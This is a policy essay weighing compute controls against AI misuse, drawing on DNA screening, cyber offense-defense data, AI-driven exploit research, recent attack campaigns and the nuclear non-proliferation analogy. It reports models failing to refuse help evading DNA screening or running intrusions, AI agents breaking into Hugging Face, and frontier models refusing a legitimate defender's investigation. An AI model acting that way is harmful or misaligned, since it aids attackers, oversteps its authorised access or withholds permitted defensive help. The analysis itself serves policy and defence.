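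Yet governments have done much less about DNA than about chips. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which also set the reporting threshold for large training runs, would have required federally funded researchers to buy DNA from companies that screen their orders. President Trump revoked it before that requirement took effect. His replacement was meant to extend screening to other researchers, but the deadline for a new framework passed without one. In February 2026, two senators introduced a bill to make screening compulsory. According to Transformer, nobody in the United States was required to screen orders at the time, and Batalis remarked that a bad actor might not even need to evade screening.

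Screening has its own limits. A database can only contain sequences that somebody has already identified as dangerous, and new design tools may produce others. Screening also does nothing about chemical weapons, which Aum used in its worst attack. And AI might help people get past screening. In Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6, no model could reliably design orders that both escaped screening and worked. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests for such help. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout.

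Controls on materials can work even when nobody catches the buyer. Aum Shinrikyo had the money to order what it wanted from a legitimate supplier, but the fear of leaving a record apparently deterred it.

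## Whether defenders with more compute can stay ahead

Screening DNA orders protects people even if nobody has a better AI model than the attacker. Supporters of the compute argument often argue instead that, although small and hostile actors may get dangerous models, companies and governments with more compute will have better ones and can use them to counter the harm. If they are right, premise 5 holds in a weaker form, because the systems a small actor could get would be dangerous only to people nobody had defended.

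In software security, defenders with more compute have partly managed to stay ahead. They got a head start in 2026 but lost much of it, because finding flaws is faster than getting everyone to install the fixes. In biology, a better model helps defenders much less.

### Two ways to use a head start

During the critical period that Heim and Pilz describe, before a dangerous capability spreads, defenders have time to use the leading developers' models to find and repair weaknesses. In hacking, this period lasts roughly four to seven months. Even after that, the developers' newer models may find flaws that the attackers' models miss.

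Anthropic tried to keep defenders ahead through Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April 2026, which gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues write that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. At the end of August, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which Fasano's team considers comparable to Mythos at building exploits, so the defenders' head start was less than five months. For the easier job of spotting flaws, it may have been only about ten weeks. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that the security company Semgrep tested GLM-5.2 within days of its release on 13 June and found it roughly as good as Mythos at some targeted detection tasks.

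In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that nobody can stop AI capabilities from spreading for long, because the cost of reaching any fixed level keeps falling. She thinks trying to stop them would take more and more intrusive control over ordinary computing. But a capability still appears in a few expensive models before it becomes widespread. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer" and wants society to use it to become harder to harm.

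Toner's argument depends less on defenders keeping their lead in compute than Heim and Pilz's does. In her account, the lead gives people time to prepare, which helps only if they use it. If a government uses the buffer to make DNA screening compulsory, the protection lasts even if the attacker later has as good a model as anyone. The defensive tools that Heim and Pilz describe, by contrast, are useful only while they find things that the attacker's model doesn't.

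### What happens when both sides search harder

AI gives attackers and defenders the same new ability to search for flaws, so it is not obvious which side gains. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) found that in several kinds of conflict, more investment by both sides first helps the attacker and then helps the defender. In an invasion, for example, a small defending army leaves gaps in a long border that a small invading army can walk through, but if both armies grow large enough, the defender can guard the whole border.

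Software flaws may work the same way, because a program has a limited number of them. Suppose an attacker has a probability a of finding any particular flaw, and a defender searches n times as hard. If each unit of searching is independent, the defender misses the flaw with probability (1 − a)^n. The chance that the attacker knows of a flaw which the defender has missed is then

a(1 − a)^n

If the attacker and defender search equally hard, the share of flaws that only the attacker has found peaks at 25 per cent, when each side has found half of them, and falls towards zero as both find nearly all of them. If the defender searches ten times as hard, the share peaks at about 3.5 per cent. At that peak, the attacker would still almost certainly have at least one flaw to himself in a program with 100 flaws, but the share falls towards zero much sooner than it does with equal effort.

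The formula assumes that a flaw is harmless as soon as the defender finds it. Suppose instead that a tenth of computers have not been patched at any given time. The table gives the chance that an attacker can use a particular flaw against a randomly chosen computer.

| Share of flaws the attacker finds | Defender searches equally hard | Defender searches ten times as hard | Ten times as hard, but a tenth of computers lack the repairs |
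|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 25% | 0.05% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 9% | almost 0 | 9.0% |
| 99% | 1% | almost 0 | 9.9% |

In the last column, the defender's advantage in compute eventually hardly matters. Both sides find every flaw and the defender repairs them all, but the attacker can still break into the tenth of computers whose owners have not installed the repairs. Those owners become worse off as both sides search more. Even this result is too favorable to defenders, because it assumes that the attacker has to find the flaw himself.

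### Why a repair can help the attacker

When a company publishes a fix for a program, anyone can compare the old and new versions, work out what was wrong, and use that knowledge to attack users who have not yet installed the fix. The time between a fix's publication and its installation is called the patch gap. In the past, this gap was often tolerable because experts needed weeks to work out the flaw from the fix. The WannaCry attack of 2017, for example, came 59 days after Microsoft published a fix for the flaw it exploited.

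*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI shortens that time. (An N-day is a flaw that the public already knows about.) The researchers, who work for Anthropic, gave six Claude models 18 security fixes for part of the Firefox browser, without internet access or the confidential reports behind the fixes. Mythos Preview turned eight into working exploits in about 12 hours. It finished the first in under an hour, 18 days before Mozilla, Firefox's developer, released the repaired version to users. Opus 4.8, the next best model, produced two.

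They then tested the models on 21 fixes to the core of Microsoft Windows, whose source code is secret. Mythos Preview built eight complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. No other model built any. Microsoft had rated one of the eight flaws as unlikely to be exploited. Its ratings may need to change, because human judgments of an attack's difficulty are no longer a good guide to what a model can do.

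The eight exploits are not enough on their own to break into a stranger's computer. The Firefox exploits worked against a single component without the rest of the browser's defences, and the Windows ones need an attacker who already has some access. Xiao and colleagues also point out that a real attacker has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Even so, installing fixes looks very slow by comparison. Windows Autopatch, an automatic update service that is probably faster than most companies' own procedures, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90 per cent of a company's computers and forces a restart only on day 11.

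In June, a closed model had that ability. By October, Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI had shown that an open model could do something similar. They gave GLM-5.3 the published fixes for six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, and up to 48 hours for each. It compromised all six, so that visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the visitor's computer. Each success cost about $1,000 in compute, and no provider's safeguards stopped the work.

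That price excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including experiments and a realistic test environment, so a first-time attacker would need more than $1,000 and a lot of patience. They spent about the same on Google's Chrome but failed to break into it. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, and this should make later attacks of the same kind harder.

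Chrome's resistance gives some support to the view that a rich defender can hold off an open model, but Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger model might have succeeded. They make no claim about whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

More compute could shorten the patch gap, because models can test repairs quickly and testing is one reason companies wait before releasing them. Other remedies have little to do with AI. Developers can keep a repair private until the new version is ready, and Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Xiao and colleagues also suggest reducing the number of flaws by rewriting important programs in languages that rule out whole classes of error. According to Sundararajan in *Black October*, Anthropic has used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what it should, on more than 100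 open-source software libraries. Work like this would bring software closer to Garfinkel and Dafoe's favourable end, where few flaws remain to find. People with a lot of compute can do much more of this work.

Industrial control systems and medical devices will gain least from defenders' extra compute. Even if a better model finds a flaw sooner, their owners may have to wait for scheduled maintenance, or for the manufacturer to supply an update, before they can fix it.

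### The months after GLM-5.3

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, treated the release of GLM-5.3 as a test of whether open-weight hacking models are as dangerous as some people had predicted. If they were, the release should have led to visible damage. More than a month after Z.ai released the weights, he saw little public evidence of change, even though he considered the model equivalent to Mythos. Rob Wiblin had said on his podcast in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos. Lambert concluded that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally published it.

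Five serious security problems became public between 16 and 23 October, in what security specialists called Black October. Two were flaws in PHP, a programming language reportedly used by about 70 per cent of websites. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that he should have defined "fine" more precisely. He now expects a costly change in how the industry works with software, but still thinks there is a big difference between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down.

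The October flaws are poor evidence against open models, because defenders with closed models found the most famous ones. Sundararajan reports that the company Calif, using OpenAI's models, and Google's security firm Wiz, using Google's own, both discovered the PHP flaws. People had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible but had never made one work. Details leaked before the repair was ready, and the head of the internet company Cloudflare said that attempted attacks rose from thousands to millions. Defenders had a real advantage in finding the flaws, but it nearly led to disaster while they were being repaired, when volunteers without OpenAI's resources did much of the work.

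*PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by the security company Hacktron, gives the clearest account of the attacks that followed, which were serious but uneven. One campaign used the PHP flaws to take over 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. But Wiz had seen no complete attack succeed on the systems it monitors, because the exploit had to be adapted to each target. When Hacktron tried that adaptation with several models, frontier models managed it within hours and none of the open models succeeded. This is some of the best evidence that having a stronger model still made a difference in October, though Hacktron expects the gap to narrow.

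The repairs spread slowly even though the whole industry was paying attention. In the first week the number of vulnerable machines on the internet fell by about 67 per cent, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one. Attackers also exploited flaws in Plex, a program for home media servers, more than two months after the company had fixed them. Installing an update does not always remove the flaw. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) describes how Alpine Linux, a volunteer software project, updated its GitLab server after an attempted attack but remained exposed because the flaw was in the separate Ruby software underneath.

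Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026). The open weights of GLM-5.3 can't have caused much of the increase, because Z.ai published them only at the end of that month.

### What attackers actually used

Reports from November 2026 give a better, less dramatic picture of real attackers than the laboratory results do. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes a campaign uncovered by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team. In August and September, one person or a small team used Cairn, a free program that lets a model plan and carry out an intrusion step by step. They ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, including chip manufacturers,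 defence bodies and human rights groups, and got into ten. They used GLM-5.2 for 13 of the operations and two DeepSeek models for the other 12, and none of the models refused.

None of these models was the best open model of the time. The attackers mostly exploited familiar flaws, such as weak passwords, and Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks but not their sophistication. Ordinary precautions would still have worked. AI gave the attackers extra labour, so one operator could work on 19 targets within two weeks.

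This complicates both sides' arguments. Lambert can say that nothing here needed a model like Mythos. But the defenders' better models did not help the ten organisations, because those organisations lacked good passwords and up-to-date software.

Another campaign used ARTEX, a similar program. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that a China-linked group targeted more than 200 organisations in under two weeks from 17 October, and that the security company CrowdStrike confirmed further activity inside nine of them. A single intrusion used about 1.4 billion tokens, which would cost about $17 at the price AISI paid for DeepSeek V4-Pro. ARTEX's developer withdrew the program in October because of misuse, but copies still circulate.

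Attackers can also find new flaws in software that no wealthy defender has checked. In an operation that Amazon uncovered, agents running on Cairn spent most of a day failing to get into a university's servers, then discovered an unknown flaw in an open-source medical imaging program and used it to get in. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) also describes a separate campaign in which an operator used Cairn and two other programs to compromise at least 27 companies, mostly online shops, and steal more than 600,000 card records. Project Glasswing looked for flaws in critical software, but there are a great many small programs, and defenders are unlikely to check one that only a few laboratories use.

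It is hard to determine whether a particular model was used in an attack. Cairn and ARTEX work with many models, open or closed, and CrowdStrike could not identify one of the two models in the ARTEX campaign. In the attack on the 24 firewalls, researchers found signs of AI-assisted tools but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. Google found a server that automatically turned newly published patches into attacks, using connections to several frontier models as well as models running locally. Investigators often learn which model an attacker used only because the attacker left their server open to the public, so the known cases probably overrepresent careless attackers.

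Even when investigators can identify the model used in an attack, they can't be sure what would have happened without it, since an attacker with no access to GLM-5.2 might have used DeepSeek or a stolen account. The natural experiment also has no comparison group. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the same weeks, the new attack programs were spreading, and defenders were searching harder than ever. In November, Unit 42 published findings about operations that began in August, so attacks that started with GLM-5.3 in September may only be coming to light now. The evidence so far counts against a sudden collapse of the internet, but it gives little indication of whether open models have made attacks 10 per cent more common or twice as common.

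### When the defender has the weaker model

The argument assumes that the defender has more compute than the attacker, which isn't always true. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had far less compute and worse models than OpenAI. *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the leading closed models had refused to help.

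In this case, a model a few months behind the frontier was enough for the defender. The Next Web reports that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, while SaferAI's director considers this overstated. One case can't settle the question. Investigating an intrusion also differs from preventing one, because the defender has records to study and the intruder no longer has the advantage of surprise. But the case does show that a lead in compute protects only defenders who can use it.

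Small attackers can also steal access to AI that they couldn't afford to buy. Google's security firm Mandiant investigated thefts of AI access in which fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day, and in the worst cases reached $1 million before anyone stopped them. An attacker with stolen access may briefly be able to spend more on AI than the company they attack.

### Biology

In software, a defender can find a flaw, repair it once and send the repair to every user over the internet. In biology, nobody can list the human body's weaknesses to infection and remove them. The defender usually has to wait for a particular disease to appear, and the cure has to reach people one at a time.

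Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took far less time to design than to test and manufacture. The company settled on the design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Trials and manufacturing took the eleven months in between, so the vaccine would have arrived at practically the same time even if AI had reduced those two days to two minutes. It took most of another year to give half the world's population a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, so the patch gap was in effect nearly two years.

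A better model might suggest a vaccine more likely to pass its trials, improve the manufacturing process, or help to spot an outbreak sooner. If infections double every week, a response that starts one week earlier faces half as many cases, and one that starts a hundred days earlier faces roughly a twenty-thousandth as many. But a model can only analyse samples that somebody has collected, so a larger data centre won't help a country detect outbreaks if it doesn't test its waste water or its patients.

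Compute probably helps defenders most before an attack, in screening DNA orders. In 2025 a Microsoft-led team showed that screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of known toxins. The team worked with suppliers to update the software before publishing, and it then caught most of the designs, but not all. This is much like finding and fixing a software flaw, and better models should help defenders recognise more disguised sequences.

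Other defences don't require an advantage in AI. Good masks, clean indoor air and stocks of protective equipment work against many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has identified. They are expensive, and most of the cost is in making and installing the equipment.

A better model also gives the defender little protection against an attacker who needs only a fixed amount of help. Heim and Pilz advise governments to respond early to capabilities that strongly favour the attacker, if necessary by tightening control over compute to delay their spread. In hacking, a delay of a few months was long enough to find thousands of flaws. In biology, the same delay would not have covered the trials of the fastest COVID-19 vaccines, so most of the protection has to be in place before a dangerous model exists.

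## The comparison with nuclear weapons controls

More than eighty years after the first nuclear explosion, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has ever had one. Supporters of compute controls often cite this record because governments achieved it largely by controlling one scarce input, fissile material. The comparison works fairly well for a state that wants to do enormous training runs, but badly for small groups, mainly because a trained model, unlike enriched uranium, can be copied by anyone.

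### Why the material was harder to get than the design

An atomic bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms can split in a very fast chain reaction. In practice this is either plutonium, which forms inside nuclear reactors, or uranium with a high share of the lighter form, uranium-235. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and raising that share, which is called enrichment, takes an industrial plant.

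In 1964 Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began a secret test of how far a country could get in designing a nuclear weapon without classified information. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that gets government records declassified, has published redacted versions of the reports. The laboratory assigned two physicists with new doctorates, and a third joined them a year later. They could read only public literature. Their supervisors communicated with them in writing to avoid giving hints through facial expressions.

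The physicists chose the harder of the two basic designs, a plutonium bomb compressed by ordinary explosives, partly because they found it more interesting. They had finished by 1967, after about three person-years of work. One of them later recalled hearing from the laboratory that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly the size of Hiroshima's. The Nuclear Museum is more cautious, because the censors removed so much that outsiders cannot confirm the design would have worked.

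Making the plutonium would have been a much bigger job. The imagined country would have needed a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants to produce 50 kilograms, at a cost of about $60 million at the time. Running them would have taken several hundred employees and another $10 million a year.

This "Nth Country Experiment" does not show that knowledge was unimportant. The laboratory's staff doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. The three also never had to build the bomb, which would have taken the kind of practised skill that Aum Shinrikyo's biologists lacked. But a government could make a bomb very hard to get by guarding the fissile material, even if it left physics books in the libraries.

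### The treaty and the inspectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. The five states that already had nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to work towards disarmament. Almost every state has signed, but India, Israel and Pakistan have not, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). North Korea joined and later announced that it was leaving.

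The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Much of this work is bookkeeping. A plant's operator declares how much uranium or plutonium it has, and inspectors measure the material, attach seals and install cameras. The checks vary by country. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* describes how the five recognised nuclear powers voluntarily offer selected facilities for inspection, while in India, Israel and Pakistan the agency covers only particular items.

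The agency decides how often to visit using the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which it can't rule out somebody making a bomb. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, gives the main values as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more. Inspectors should visit often enough that a state cannot divert that much between visits.

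The IAEA's figures partly reflect its budget. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, and if the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often on a budget that is already too small. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an analysis from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American think tank, cites a proposal to cut the figures about eightfold, to roughly one kilogram for plutonium.

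### A smuggling network and a mostly good record

The best-known failure of these controls was the work of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to a European enrichment company and took designs back to Pakistan for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. Pakistan used the designs to build its own enrichment plant, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using parts from workshops in several countries, until Western governments intercepted a shipment to Libya in 2003.

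Khan's customers could get around controls on fissile material because they were buying the means to make their own. Many of the parts also had civilian uses. Yet Libya, which had oil money, designs and a willing supplier, never built a bomb. Even with help from Khan's network, a buyer still had to build and run an industrial plant, which was difficult.

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are still only nine. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that together they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them. Kennedy was describing a danger he wanted to avoid, so the difference between his number and the actual one doesn't measure what the controls achieved. Many countries that could have built bombs decided against it, some of them because the United States had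 promised to defend them.

Sastry and colleagues think the controls "likely deserve some credit", which seems about right for states. The case for crediting them is stronger with terrorists, who have no allies to reassure them and may not fear retaliation. Aum Shinrikyo wanted nuclear weapons as well as biological ones, but no group like it can run a reactor or an enrichment plant in secret.

The system is also under strain. In May 2026, the conference that reviews the treaty every few years ended without agreement for the third time in a row. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to a dispute over Iran.

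### Chips as the scarce input

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare AI computing with uranium enrichment. A chip corresponds to a centrifuge, a data centre to an enrichment plant, and the data passing through the chips to the uranium. Both processes are slow and expensive, and both produce something with good and bad uses. Chips look easier to control in one respect, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, while each item of equipment overseen by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of governments that coordinates nuclear export rules, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

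AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) replies that AI has no input that governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium or enriched uranium. It cites chip smuggling to China and predicts that Chinese companies will catch up in time. Its claim that nuclear technology depends on finite raw materials found in only a few places is misleading, because countries on several continents mine uranium, and plutonium for bombs is made in reactors. Fissile material is scarce because, like advanced chips, it is hard to manufacture. Smuggling doesn't prove that chip controls are useless, since nuclear controls remained useful after A. Q. Khan's smuggling network.

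A better reason to think chips are harder to withhold is that a developer who cannot get the best ones can use a larger number of worse ones, while no amount of natural uranium will make a bomb. Using worse chips costs more and wastes electricity, and at some size it stops being practical. Restricting chips therefore makes development more expensive, but does not rule it out in the way that withholding fissile material can rule out a nuclear weapon.

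### A bomb uses up its material

A hundred plutonium bombs require about a hundred times as much plutonium as one, or 800 kilograms by the IAEA's figure. The controls therefore hinder a state each time it tries to build another weapon, and a thief who steals enough plutonium for one bomb can make only one.

A developer pays for the training compute only once, and after that anyone with the weights can copy them at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues are sympathetic to the comparison with nuclear controls, but they find no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of weights. Someone who has a bomb design still needs plutonium to build the bomb, whereas someone who downloads a model already has the product of the training compute.

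Klyman and Piliero (2024) add in *AI and the A-bomb* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*) that helping another country get nuclear weapons means moving reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists, which intelligence agencies have a good chance of noticing. An AI model can be shared without moving anything heavy.

The comparison partly holds for mass surveillance, but not for a single network attack. Watching each additional person takes more chips, much as building each additional bomb takes more plutonium.

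### Cheaper enrichment and cheaper training

The amount of material a bomb needs depends somewhat on the designer's skill, which is one reason experts disagree about the significant quantity. But physics sets a minimum, and Moore quotes a colleague as saying that the agency's figures for uranium have stayed the same since 1980. The most radical proposal would cut them eightfold. With methods improving sixfold a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls eightfold in about fourteen months, and at threefold a year it takes just under two years. If the plutonium needed for a bomb had fallen threefold a year, 8 kilograms would have shrunk within a decade to about a seventh of a gram, an amount inspectors could hardly have tracked.

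Enriching uranium became much cheaper over time. The first large American plants forced uranium gas through porous barriers, which took enormous amounts of electricity. Centrifuges need only a few per cent as much. A centrifuge plant can also be smaller and easier to hide, which is largely why Khan's designs were worth buying. The fall in production costs therefore weakened nuclear controls, as critics of compute controls would expect.

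Centrifuges make enrichment cheaper, just as better chips make arithmetic cheaper, but a bomb still requires roughly the same amount of uranium at the same purity. Better bomb designs save some material, but the savings are unlike the yearly fall in the number of operations an AI developer needs to reach a given level of capability.

Arms-control experts use "breakout time" to mean the minimum time a state would need to enrich enough uranium for its first bomb. It gets shorter when the state adds centrifuges or installs better ones, and inspectors can count those. A rough equivalent for AI is the time a state's chips would take to train a model with a dangerous capability. If that takes 10^26 operations, 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would need 29 days. If training methods a year later needed only a third as many operations, the same chips could do it in less than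 ten days, and inspectors visiting the building would see no change.

### Civilian uses

Klyman and Piliero think the spread of nuclear weapons is much easier to prevent because civilian and military nuclear programmes are clearly separate. A country can run power stations without using bomb-grade uranium or extracting plutonium from the used fuel. US agreements with nearly 50 countries rely on this difference. An AI model's peaceful uses can't be separated in this way, because a model that can help a chemist find a drug may also help someone make a nerve toxin.

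Civilian and military nuclear technology overlap. France extracts plutonium, which can also be used in bombs, from used reactor fuel to make more fuel. Enriching uranium for a power station takes well over half the work of enriching it for a bomb, which is why Iran's enrichment has caused so much alarm. But inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium and object when the level gets too high. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is its training compute, which is a poor guide to the harm someone could do with the model.

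AI Frontiers objects more broadly that AI is useful almost everywhere, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Restricting AI would therefore mean giving up far more, and people would try harder to get round the restrictions. It points out that having more physicists also helps a country build nuclear weapons, yet no government regulates physics degrees as it regulates weapons.

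Sastry and colleagues partly answer this objection. They estimate that in 2022 AI chips for data centres were less than 1 per cent of all advanced chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips produced. A government could control these and leave phones, cars and laptops alone, which should reassure people who fear state control of all computing. But nearly everyone who buys the controlled chips has a legitimate use for them, so the objection still applies to those buyers.

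Governments could control AI chips without blocking their sale. The owner of a nuclear power station can keep uranium but has to account for it, and governments could require the same of chip owners. This would cost the economy much less than denying them chips.

### Counting chips like uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, as part of non-proliferation measures aimed at "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. For relations between the great powers, they rely on deterrence, with each state ready to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI.

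Under the plan, anyone selling a high-end chip would need a licence that names the recipient, but sellers with a good record could report each sale instead. Inspectors would check the number of chips in a data centre against the declared number, with the help of cameras that reveal tampering. Owners of worn-out chips would have to prove that they had destroyed them.

Inspectors would find chips harder to track than uranium because chips don't emit telltale radiation. Sastry and colleagues note that border guards can detect nuclear material by its radiation, and that much of the IAEA's work also depends on radiation. Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily find an undeclared data centre, but they don't consider that a state might disguise one as part of an aluminium smelter. Nuclear sites are not always easy to find either. The world learned of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz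 only in 2002, while Iran was building it.

One advantage of chips is that engineers can design them to report their location. The chip exchanges signals with several stations at known places, and each station measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so if an answer comes back within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther from a station, but he can't make it seem nearer than it is. A chip could also stop working unless it regularly received fresh permission. Hendrycks and colleagues think that software updates could add such features to existing chips, though they don't claim that the features would be foolproof. Someone who already has smuggled chips would have good reason not to install the update.

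A more basic difficulty is deciding how many missing chips should cause alarm, because the number depends on what someone wants to do with them. Any plutonium bomb needs a few kilograms of plutonium, so the same significant quantity applies to both states and terrorists.

| Purpose | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| Train a model with 10^26 operations in three months | 32,000 |
| Train a model the size of Kimi K2.5 in a month | 5,600 |
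| Reproduce a 2023 model on the scale of GPT-4 in six weeks, if methods improve sixfold a year | 64 |
| Run a downloaded model with a trillion parameters | 8 |

An inspector looking for the first of these could overlook thousands of chips without much harm. To catch the last, he would have to notice a single server missing from a world stock of many millions of chips, and if the group rented its server, nothing would be missing. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling into China by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, enough for about twenty of the largest runs in the table or for more than 80,000 small groups with a server each.

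Hendrycks and colleagues want to use chip accounting mainly against terrorists, but it works worst against them. It would work better against a small hostile state that wanted to train its own models. They argue that restricting compute limits rogue actors because training compute and benchmark performance are more than 95 per cent correlated. This correlation suggests that a group with few chips would train only a weak model, but the group has no need to train one when it can download a better one.

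Their answer is to add two layers to chip accounting. One is protecting the weights, and the other is for developers to build safeguards into their models and check who their customers are. They think publicly releasing weights that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction could be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists could then get the weights too. For this reason they propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist, rather than trying to make American laboratories secure against the best foreign spies, which they think would take years and drive away many of the researchers.

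### Whether to imitate the nuclear treaty

A ban on releasing certain weights would address the danger from small groups much more directly than a register of chips, but governments would have trouble deciding which models it covers. A model can outscore most expert virologists on a written test, as OpenAI's o3 did, without enabling most beginners to complete the laboratory work. A limit based on written tests might therefore forbid some models that people have already downloaded. Basing the limit on proven help in the laboratory would require long, expensive trials, and the results might come after the model's release.

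China would also have to agree, since the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to see that agreeing is in its interest. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons because neither country wanted terrorists to have them. A similar shared interest is plausible for biological weapons but less so for hacking, since governments want hacking tools for themselves and might welcome attacks on a rival's companies.

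Another argument in AI Frontiers against copying the nuclear treaty is that AI has no equivalent of a first bomb, because its value rises gradually with performance. Even one old-fashioned nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, so it makes sense to organise nuclear controls around preventing the first. Guarding the best AI models achieves little if slightly weaker ones are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies. AI Frontiers favours strengthening existing bodies instead, such as those that regulate medicines and civil aviation.

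Supporters of non-proliferation can reply that AI progress may help an attacker suddenly even if it changes the economy gradually. Advice on making a biological weapon is useless until it is good enough to work, and a government would strongly want to stop the first model that can give such advice from spreading. They could add that a terrorist does not care about aviation standards. But ordinary regulators can still make an attack harder, for example by requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders.

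Klyman and Piliero prefer agreements about what states do with AI. Their examples include the promise that Presidents Obama and Xi made in 2015 not to steal intellectual property by hacking, and the Outer Space Treaty, which makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. Terrorists and fraudsters don't sign such agreements, but a rule like the treaty's could still help against them. If China were answerable for damage done with a Chinese company's open weights, its government would have a reason to examine the next model before the company published it.

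These positions are closer than they sound. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that non-proliferation is not a permanent solution, but say it gives governments time to protect infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. This is similar to Toner's adaptation buffer. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls can provide time and says the important question is how to use it. They mainly disagree about how much time controls provide and what is worth giving up for it. Nuclear controls have kept bombs from terrorists for decades, whereas the best open-weight hacking models follow the closed ones within months.

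The nuclear example is also a poor guide to timing. Sastry and colleagues describe how the nuclear rules developed piecemeal over decades, mostly in response to crises. This was tolerable because a country that broke the rules still needed time to make its material, and others could press it to stop. That approach would not work for an AI model that thousands of strangers have already copied, because nobody could press them all to delete it.

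### If a dangerous capability needs no scarce input

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, imagines a world in which nuclear bombs do not need fissile material. In 1933, a physicist discovers how to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Bostrom uses the story to ask what a government could do about such a discovery.

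A government could try to suppress the knowledge by closing physics departments. But the scientists who lost their jobs would wonder why, some would work it out, and people in other countries would make the same discovery independently. It could try to ban the materials, but glass and batteries are everywhere, and people would hide some. In what he calls the optimistic version, Bostrom expects informers, constant surveillance and police raids on private homes after a few cities had been destroyed.

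His argument depends on numbers. If N people are able to carry out an attack and each has an independent probability m of wanting to, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − m)^N

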